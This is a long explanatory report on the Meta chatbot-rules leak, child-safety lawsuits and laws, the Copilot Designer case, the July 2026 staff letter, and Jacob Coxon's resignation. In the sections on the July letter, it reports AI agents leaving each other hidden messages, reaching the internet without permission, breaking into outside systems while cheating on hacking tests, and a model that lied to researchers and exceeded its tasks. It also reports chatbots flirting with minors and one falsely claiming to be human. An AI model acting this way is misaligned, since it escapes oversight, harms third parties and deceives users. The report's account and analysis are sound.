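Stone told Reuters that Meta had not revised the other passages the agency had asked about, which suggests that the company was responding more to embarrassment than to a fresh look at its rules. Meta had no comment on the examples about race and false stories, and it declined to release the updated document. When OpenAI dropped its exit contracts, former employees could read the new terms, but nobody outside Meta can check what replaced the deleted lines.

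### What the senators and states could do

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a subcommittee on crime, opened an investigation of Meta on 15 August. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), he gave the company until 19 September to hand over every version of the rules and its safety reviews concerning minors. He also wanted records showing who decided to change the rules, when and why. A few days later, a bipartisan group of senators asked Meta to publish its updated rules and forbid romantic chats with minors, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62*.

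Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, went further on 8 September and asked Meta to keep minors off its chatbots altogether. Markey (2025) pointed out that he had made the same request in September 2023 and that Meta had ignored it. The leak gave him much better evidence for the request, but he could not force Meta to comply.

Hawley's subcommittee had more power, but how much it learned is unclear. Zuckerberg declined to testify. In mid-September three parents told the subcommittee how chatbots had harmed their children, and Hawley then demanded documents from Character.AI, Google, OpenAI and Snap as well as Meta by 17 October, according to his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025).

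Meta handed over some documents, including internal risk assessments, but missed the deadline for the full set, according to a November update to *Senator Hawley Opens Probe Into Meta’s AI Policies Following Child Safety Concerns* (Werner, 2025). Werner also reports that senators called Meta's answers incomplete and that Hawley raised the possibility of subpoenas, but gives no source for any of this. There is no public sign that the subcommittee issued subpoenas or published what it received, so the inquiry has not publicly answered Hawley's question about who approved the rules.

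The state attorneys general returned to the subject in late August, when 44 of them wrote to Meta and other AI companies to demand better protection for children. The letter was a warning with no legal force, but its signers could sue. Texas also opened an investigation of Meta and Character.AI that month, but it was about chatbots that posed as mental health services. Meta's settlement with the states in 2026 came from an older dispute over social media.

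### The lawsuits over young users' deaths

Reuters reported the leak while families were suing other chatbot companies. In October 2024, Megan Garcia had sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. On 26 August 2025, twelve days after the Reuters story, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him and advised him on how to do it. Meta was not a defendant in either case.

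These cases and the leak put pressure on the same officials at the same time. On 11 September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots, which behave like a friend or partner. The companies included Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's parent company. The FTC (2025) used its power to collect information for a study, so the orders didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. The FTC also asked how the companies make money from users' attention and approve new characters.

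Two of the three commissioners published their reasons. *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (2025) begins with Adam Raine's death, then cites press reports of sexual conversations with minors and quotes Meta's leaked rules. *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025) doesn't mention the rules. It cites news stories from April and May, including the *Journal*'s, and Holyoak had already urged the FTC to carry out such a study in speeches that spring. The leak therefore contributed to the inquiry but was probably not the most important cause.

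The FTC had apparently published no findings from the study by early December 2026. It had also opened a separate investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. CBS News linked that investigation to wider concerns about AI in *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.

The lawsuits led to changes that can't be attributed to the leak. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT within days of the Raine suit. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, and in January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle lawsuits over suicides and mental health crises, as The American Bazaar reported. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that companies had settled five wrongful-death cases over companion chatbots by August 2026.

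### SB 243 and the bills in Congress

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, also owes more to a death than to the leak. State senator Steve Padilla introduced it in January 2025, and Garcia campaigned for it. The state Senate had passed it by early June, more than two months before the Reuters story. The leak may have won it some votes in the final weeks, but this is unproven.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies must tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding when users mention suicide. If a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Mills points out that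 this lets people sue without waiting for a regulator to act.

SB 243 might not have prevented the conversations that Meta's rules allowed. The law requires reasonable measures to stop chatbots from producing sexually explicit images for minors or telling them to engage in sexually explicit conduct, but this does not cover romantic compliments. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, on the day he signed SB 243. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that could foreseeably cause certain harms. Newsom said it could lead to a complete ban on minors using such products.

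The leak led to action in Congress but has not yet changed the law. It prompted Hawley to open his inquiry, which led to the hearing with the three parents. In October 2025, he and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and make every chatbot disclose that it isn't human. Companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urged them to harm themselves, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office.

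Hawley presented the bill to the Senate Judiciary Committee as a response to children's suicides, Medill reported, and the committee approved it 22–0 in April 2026. Civil liberties groups objected that some of its language was too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. The full Senate had apparently not voted on it by early December.

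The House and Senate had not agreed on other bills. The House passed a package on children's online safety in June 2026, but Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) explained that a competing Senate measure made its future uncertain. On 5 August a Senate committee advanced four proposals, some of them about chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that several senators had called the House package "toothless". Like the AI whistleblower bill, all of these will lapse in January if they haven't passed.

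State legislatures moved faster. In June 2026, New York's legislature gave final approval to a ban on companion chatbots for under-18s, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). By August, legislators across the country had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety.

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argued that many of these bills copy age checks and bans that had already failed on social media, and would cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose preferred parental controls, transparency and safeguards aimed at documented harms. But parental controls would not have dealt with the problem in Meta's document, because parents had no way to know what the rules allowed.

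### Meta's limits on teenagers

In late August 2025 Meta said it would train its chatbots to avoid sexual content, self-harm and eating disorders in conversations with teenagers. The leak contributed to these new limits and probably accounts for the ones on sexual content. But the passages Reuters published on children were about romance, and Meta's announcement came three days after the Raine suit. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had also just found that Meta AI planned dangerous activities with teenagers.

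On 17 October, Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, announced parental controls in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025). Parents would be able to switch off their teenagers' private chats with AI characters, block particular characters and see which topics came up. On 23 January 2026, before those controls were available, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide. In July, its announcement still gave no date for restoring access.

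Meta said it was pausing teens' access to its AI characters while it built a better version. Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* (2026) noted that the company faced the FTC and Texas inquiries, and a child safety trial in New Mexico due to start within weeks. Meta's lawyers had tried to keep testimony about the chatbots out of that trial. The inquiries or the trial could have prompted the pause, so the leak's role in it is unproven.

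The pause went much further than the earlier fixes. The *Journal* reported that after it shared its findings in April 2025, Meta blocked accounts registered to minors from sexual role-play with its main assistant. Yet the rules that Reuters obtained that summer still permitted romance with children, so Meta had changed how one product behaved without correcting the standard behind it. Meta corrected the standard in August, but deleting a rule doesn't retrain existing models. Suspending the characters protects teenagers from them regardless of the rules, provided Meta correctly identifies which users are teenagers, though teenagers can still use the main assistant. To identify them, Meta relies on the birthday a user gives and on software that estimates age.

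None of these measures changed Meta's reason for making the chatbots flirtatious. Current and former employees told Reuters that the rules reflected the company's emphasis on engagement. That emphasis applies to adults too. In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairments, had a fatal fall while hurrying to meet a Meta chatbot that had assured him it was a real woman. PPC Land reported that four months later Meta's characters were still flirting with users and suggesting that they meet in person. The limits Meta announced after the leak cover only teenagers.

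### Shane Jones and the blocked prompts

Microsoft had made a similar quick fix a year earlier. In late 2023, Shane Jones, an engineering manager there, tested Copilot Designer, which makes images from text prompts, in his spare time. He found that harmless prompts could produce violent or sexualised pictures, and that the tool would draw teenagers with assault rifles. Jones reported this internally in December and asked Microsoft to withdraw the product until it had better safeguards. Microsoft acknowledged his report but left the product on the market and referred him to OpenAI, whose DALL-E 3 model generated the images.

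OpenAI didn't reply, so Jones posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking its board to take DALL-E 3 down. He deleted the post after Microsoft's lawyers told him to. In January 2024 he wrote to members of Congress. On 6 March he wrote to the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, and to Microsoft's board, and CNBC published his account and examples of the images the same day. He also asked Microsoft to warn users about the images and to stop rating its Android app as suitable for everyone.

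Two days later, CNBC found that Microsoft had blocked the prompts "pro choice", "pro choce" [sic] and "four twenty", all of which had appeared in CNBC's story. "Pro life" no longer worked either, and the tool no longer generated images of children playing assassins with assault rifles. The warning led directly to these changes, which Microsoft made about three months after Jones first reported the problem internally.

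But Jones had told Microsoft that the model itself was unsafe, and had given the prompts as examples. Banning phrases blocks those prompts, but the model can still make the same pictures in response to different words. The prompt "car accident", which was also in CNBC's story, still produced pools of blood and disfigured bodies after the fix. Microsoft kept Copilot Designer on sale.

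## The July 2026 staff letter on the pace of AI, and the pauses that followed

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI models had broken into outside organisations' systems during testing. On 28 July, between the two disclosures, more than 1,100 employees of frontier laboratories asked the US government in a letter to help create ways to slow AI development. Both companies paused some of their training and testing that summer, and in September OpenAI cancelled a model it had planned to release. But the first pauses began before the letter, and the companies said they paused because of the break-ins.

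### Three disclosures in two weeks

On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems and reached some internal data and credentials (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). It did not yet know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI (2026) admitted that its own models were responsible: GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and a more capable research model. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, and they had broken in while looking for the answers to the test.

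An internal OpenAI team had noticed in late May that agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not realise how significant this was. OpenAI conceded that some of the early signals should have prompted a faster response.

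OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations, in one case as early as April (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed nothing. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July. On 4 August Britain's AI Security Institute reported another case, from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5.

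OpenAI's disclosure was also a public warning, and its effect is better documented than the staff letter's. Anthropic named it as the reason for the review and halted its tests two days after OpenAI published, so the halt was a direct effect.

### What the signers asked for

The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), is about the automation of AI research, in which AI systems would build better AI systems. It doesn't mention the break-ins. The signers wrote that the leading companies think they could be close to this automation, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to create the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

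The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet, because a company or country that slows alone may fall behind. They asked first for the tools that would make a slowdown workable. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* explained that these would have to include a way to check that everyone was keeping to an agreement. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute had asked for a verifiable pause when nobody had the means to verify one. The 2026 request was more realistic but also much vaguer. It named no speed limit, deadline or event that should trigger a slowdown, so a government could set up a small research programme and say it had complied.

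The signers included some of the most senior people in the industry:

- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan
- Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen
- Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief AI scientist
- Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind

Jan Leike, who had resigned from OpenAI with a warning in 2024, signed as an Anthropic employee.

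Reported numbers of signers differ because people kept adding their names. The letter had 1,134 signers on the day of publication, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,171 a day later. By 2 August, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, was citing 1,324.

### What stopped, and for how long

OpenAI acted first. On 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, it temporarily shut down a service that its training runs depended on and paused some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards it for good results. On 7 August, early evidence suggested that an unreleased model called Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI slowed Astra's development and told the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release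 of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

The table shows the main pauses as the companies described them in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

| Company | What it paused | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release | Two weeks | Smaller training runs and other research |
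| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 26 August | Smaller runs to test models' behaviour and the new safeguards |
| OpenAI | Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules | From 7 August, with much of it still paused on 18 August | Astra work that met the rules, and work on other models |
| Anthropic | Cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | From 23 July. Its own tests stopped only briefly, and outside testers had also resumed by 31 August | Other kinds of test |
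| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks for unreleased models | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August | Lower-risk tasks |

Neither company stopped work on its products. OpenAI said the new security work had come at "great cost". Fortune (2026) reported expert estimates that the computing power used to investigate the break-in alone cost $4 million to $15 million.

The best evidence of how much OpenAI slowed down is its own figures, published in *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026). The July shutdown sharply reduced the computing power used for reinforcement learning. Under the August restrictions, the number of processors doing this work on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the week after 7 August, but researchers moved other models onto most of the freed capacity, offsetting about 85% of the drop. OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per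 person in August than in any other month since its records began in January 2025.

This is the same kind of substitution as when Palantir took on the Maven work, but here it happened inside one company. A pause on one model moves work to the others unless it also limits total computing power.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after slowing it (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)). A short delay isn't necessarily a bad sign. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive step and argued that pacing means taking as long as it takes to meet a reasonable safety standard (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)), though in this case OpenAI set the standard itself.

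### New monitoring and a cancelled model

The new monitoring may matter more than the pauses, because it continues after training resumes. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring when it trains or tests a model on tasks that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitor raises a serious alarm, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Anthropic built software that blocks a model's attempt to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow a list of precautions.

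These are still company rules, which companies can change. Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, but it weakened that commitment in February 2026.

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The release had been due in October. In internal tests the model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to press reports summarised by Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. The cancellation didn't set OpenAI back for long, and by early December it was selling GPT-6.2 Astra.

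### The letter or the break-ins?

The letter could not have caused the first pauses, because they came before it. OpenAI shut down its training service eight days before the letter appeared, and Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests five days before. Altman said that the Hugging Face incident had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI explained its pauses on 18 August without mentioning the letter. It named that incident and Astra's hacking ability as the causes, and added that rapid progress in its own research had made the work more urgent.

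That silence is better evidence than most, because OpenAI had little reason to hide the letter's influence. Altman had told reporters that OpenAI researchers helped shape the letter, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Crediting it would also have made the company look responsive.

In its August account, Anthropic mentioned the letter only in connection with coordination across the industry. It described its own pauses separately, as decisions within one company to put safety ahead of speed. It had made some of those decisions well before the summer. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month after finding that models could cheat on some of them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring, and no public warning had called for either step.

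The letter's effect on the pauses that began after 28 July and on the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is unproven. It may have made a delay easier to defend inside the companies, but no document or statement shows this. It may also have influenced the language the companies used, since OpenAI was writing about "pacing" three weeks later.

The signers addressed their request to the US government, which had not taken it up by early December. President Trump rejected all international schemes. The White House's voluntary accord with AI companies and the bills in Congress were domestic measures.

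### When the boss signs too

Earlier in 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees had signed a different letter. They urged their companies to resist the Pentagon's demand for looser limits on military AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. Both companies made deals with the Pentagon anyway.

Signing the July letter was much safer. Amodei signed it, and Anthropic endorsed it as a company in a statement that thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. But the signers had none of the leverage of the Google staff who opposed Project Maven, because the letter asked nothing of their own companies. No executive had to choose between granting a request and losing staff. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, addressed this gap beside his signature, writing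 that he would like laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government got involved.

Management's support made the letter harder for legislators to dismiss than a warning from a professor who has never trained a large model. The managers were in charge of training such models, and they were asking for something that could slow their own work. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that agreement among so many staff of competing companies was "striking".

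A less flattering explanation is that saying nobody can slow down alone gives a chief executive an excuse not to slow down. The pauses showed that a company could stop some work by itself for a few weeks, at least after a serious security failure, but not that it could hold back for long while competitors carried on.

### The search for a common limit

On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reported that the two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

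Any such agreement needs a measure of ability that every company accepts. Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of about 10, while a better model that gives it one in five has a perplexity of about 5. Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that companies already calculate when they train models.

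Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with others on the problem, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that limiting perplexity would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company could then stay under the limit while its agents became more capable. OpenAI had reported that reinforcement learning rewarded some of the cheating that preceded the Hugging Face break-in.

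Pachocki and Kaplan had both signed the July letter, and they were now discussing the kind of technical tool it had called for. The letter could plausibly have influenced the proposal, but this is unproven. By early December the companies had not agreed on a measure or a limit.

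## Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Within hours, Evan Hubinger publicly replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science team, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views, and dozens of members of Congress called for action. Three weeks later, six companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House.

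By early December Congress had passed no law in response. Most of what officials did that autumn had begun before the post or had better-documented causes.

### What Coxon claimed

Coxon had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. In a warning of seven posts, Coxon wrote that AI models would soon be "superhuman systems that can hack anything", and that the people building them believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that executives toned this down for the press, but "I hear the same people express fear privately" (Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026)).

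Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). On the day he resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model.

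Coxon published no documents. He told a reporter that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He worried that pressure to race would eventually force a company to cut corners. But he also said that "Neither company is acting responsibly", which many readers probably took as a report of misconduct. That statement is consistent with what he told the reporter only if taking part in the race is itself irresponsible, which seems to have been his view.

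Coxon wanted the companies and countries in the AI race to slow down together. He wrote that this might require "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities" (quoted in *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo, 2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he also called on other staff to rethink their work.

Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that Coxon "fails to answer the most essential question", which is what people should do about the danger. That is a little harsh, because a temporary ban is a concrete idea and goes further than the July letter, whose signers asked only for the tools to slow down. But Coxon wrote only that a ban "may" be necessary. He did not say who should impose it, when it should start or how anyone would enforce it. No single company or government could have granted the request, and nobody could check whether it had been granted.

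### The replies from inside Anthropic

Hubinger replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) was already reporting his reply at 00:33 California time.

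Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, followed with posts in a personal capacity. He wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Two members of OpenAI's safety staff also said the laboratories should slow down.

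Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out his position on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. On 13 September he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed. As paddo points out, the two men agreed about the danger but not about the remedy. Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban on improving models, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

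Coxon's warning included a claim about what people at Anthropic believe, and people in a position to know confirmed it. Jan Leike got much less support when he left OpenAI in 2024. The replies did not show that the belief is correct. Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate that isn't based on an experiment or a body of past cases. Marks had firmer evidence for a smaller claim when he pointed to the summer's break-ins, in which models had hacked real companies though "no one asked them to do this".

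There is little sign that the post changed Anthropic or OpenAI. In June, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* had already covered Anthropic's proposal for a collective industry slowdown, so Amodei's essay continued an existing policy. In late September, Sam Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", but Nolan had reported on 9 September that the sale was already slipping towards 2027. Any link between Coxon and either decision is unproven.

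### Reasons for doubt

Some critics questioned Coxon's credentials. He said he had been at Anthropic for four months, though some critics said only six weeks, and he worked on model capabilities rather than safety. These are fair reasons not to treat him as an authority on Anthropic's safety work, but they matter less now that the head of that work has agreed with him.

His motives are easier to defend, because he had financial reasons to keep quiet. Anthropic's employees don't own any of their shares until they have stayed six months, and Coxon left after four, just before the company went public. He also still held equity in OpenAI, which a slowdown would presumably make less valuable.

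Sceptics also noticed that the *Wall Street Journal* ran an exclusive interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted, and that three accounts focused on AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes. This looks like a planned launch, but Coxon had good reason to want an audience, and, as paddo argues, planning doesn't make a warning false.

A more cynical theory was that Hubinger's reply was "fear marketing", meant to make Anthropic's technology look powerful weeks before its share sale. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* responds with similar estimates from earlier years. Geoffrey Hinton had put the risk of extinction at 10–20%, Elon Musk had gone as high as 20%, and Amodei had given a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave 5%, or 10% when asked about losing control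 of advanced AI. The survey set no time limit, while Hubinger was talking about the next ten years.

These older figures make it unlikely that anyone invented the fear for the share sale, but companies may still benefit from it. Anthropic's prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Companies mostly list risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the wording is weak evidence either way. Despite this warning, Anthropic raised about $81 billion on 19 November, and its shares rose 17% that day (Associated Press, 2026, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*).

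Newport, a computer scientist, raised a technical objection in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. An AI agent is an ordinary program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step, carries it out and records the result. Newport doubts that such a loop can become superintelligent and sees the danger in a narrow class of agents that have hacking tools, few safety checks and no supervision for days at a time. Newport argues that AI companies could stop developing these agents "with essentially zero impact on their projected revenue".

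The last claim is doubtful. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was already on sale, though OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards for the test. In late September OpenAI also announced products meant to work more persistently and independently, so long-running agents are close to the centre of its business. Newport was still worried, too. The post ends by suggesting that Congress might need to act, a conclusion similar to that of many who feared extinction.

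Some lawmakers thought the warning was overstated. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) anonymously quotes the senior Democrat on one congressional committee, who said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong". The lawmaker also said that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility, but still supported a special committee on AI, partly because it would spare their own staff from learning the subject.

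### Why this post spread and others did not

By 13 September, Coxon's first post had 169 million views and 164,000 reposts. Lichtenberg reports 6.1 million views for Leike's May 2024 resignation post and about 1 million in 48 hours for a post by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril". The figures cover different lengths of time, and X counts repeat views by the same person, but neither problem could explain why Coxon's post had 28 times as many views as Leike's.

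Mrinank Sharma had resigned from Anthropic with a similar warning seven months earlier. There is no public sign that his resignation changed anything at the company, which weakened its promise to pause dangerous training the same month he left. Kara (2026), in *Resignation of Mrinank Sharma from Anthropic and the Future of AI Safety*, saw his exit as a sign that governments' military and strategic demands were starting to override companies' safety commitments.

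One explanation for Coxon's reach is that current staff backed him up. paddo argues that their support turned one person's claim into a disclosure. It also cites the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who called the episode a preference cascade, in which people start to voice an opinion they had hidden once they see others doing so. Marks, Benton and the OpenAI staff did speak up after Coxon, but the opinion was hardly hidden. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written two days before the post that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. More than 1,100 laboratory employees had also signed the July letter, which drew far less reaction. Hubinger may have added bluntness more than corroboration, since "kill all humans" is easier to repeat than a phrase about pacing automated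 AI development.

The summer's incidents probably helped too. When Sharma resigned, AI escaping its developers' control was still mostly a prediction. By September, OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. The comparison is imperfect, because Coxon's warning was also more specific than Sharma's. It named two companies and gave a date by which everyone might be dead.

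Lichtenberg puts more weight on the backlash against AI data centres. Three polling and research groups found that American opinion turned against the centres in February and March 2026. Opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter. By September, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey disagreed that it was good to build data centres quickly, and 77% worried about electricity prices. People angry at AI companies over electricity bills may well be more willing to believe that the same companies are reckless, but there is no direct evidence that they were the ones who shared Coxon's post.

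Lichtenberg also suggests an availability cascade, Kuran and Sunstein's term for a belief that seems more plausible each time people repeat it. This describes well how a post grows from 10 million views to 100 million. It doesn't explain why Coxon's post reached 10 million when Leike's stopped at 6 million, except by luck or by who shared it early. The *Journal* interview and the quick reposts may have helped Coxon's post spread early.

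The staff replies and the incidents are the best-supported explanations, because commentators and insiders pointed to both at the time. The evidence for the data-centre theory is that two trends coincided. The explanations are compatible, and nobody can test what would have happened in September without the replies.

### What officials did that autumn

The table lists the main official responses in the United States and grades each link to Coxon's post.

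| Date in 2026 | What happened | Under way before the post? | Link to the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–11 September | Dozens of members of Congress called for action | Some of their bills were | Direct, but calls for action are not a change |
| 23 September | Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence | Yes, according to paddo | Unproven |
| 29 September | Six companies signed the White House Accord | The pressure behind it was | Unproven |
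| 5 October | New York City Council's AI hearing, with Coxon due to testify | Unclear | Direct for his invitation, unproven for the bills |
| October | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) pursued documents and testimony from AI companies | Yes, since the summer | Unproven |
| 3 November | Democrats won both houses of Congress | Yes | Unproven |
| 3 December | The companies agreed deadlines for the Accord | No, it followed from the Accord | Unproven |
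| Early December | Three major bills on frontier AI were before Congress | At least partly | Unproven |

Members of Congress reacted quickly. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan committee, and Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bill to require developers to build a "kill switch" into AI systems. Solender credited Coxon with starting the frenzy but described lawmakers as still having only "concepts of a plan".

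The Republican leaders of both chambers showed no urgency. The House was due to sit for only four more days before the election, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time for a narrow bill on data centres. Later that month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Many Democrats talked about AI as something to deal with in 2027.

Some events that coincided with Coxon's post were not reactions to it. In London, Alex Sobel introduced his bill to ban superintelligence on 8 September, hours before Coxon posted. The next day, in the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), an American coalition asked Trump to publish the government's framework for reviewing advanced models. That dispute dated back to an executive order of 2 June, which set up voluntary government reviews of models before their release. In August, the White House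 decided to keep the framework secret. Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order*, trace the June order to reports that the latest models could find and exploit security flaws at scale.

New York City Council speaker Julie Menin asked Coxon to testify on 5 October alongside representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). After Menin's office warned of subpoenas, three of the companies agreed to attend, and the council subpoenaed SpaceX's AI unit, which had not replied. Unlike the signatories of an open letter, the council can subpoena a company that doesn't respond.

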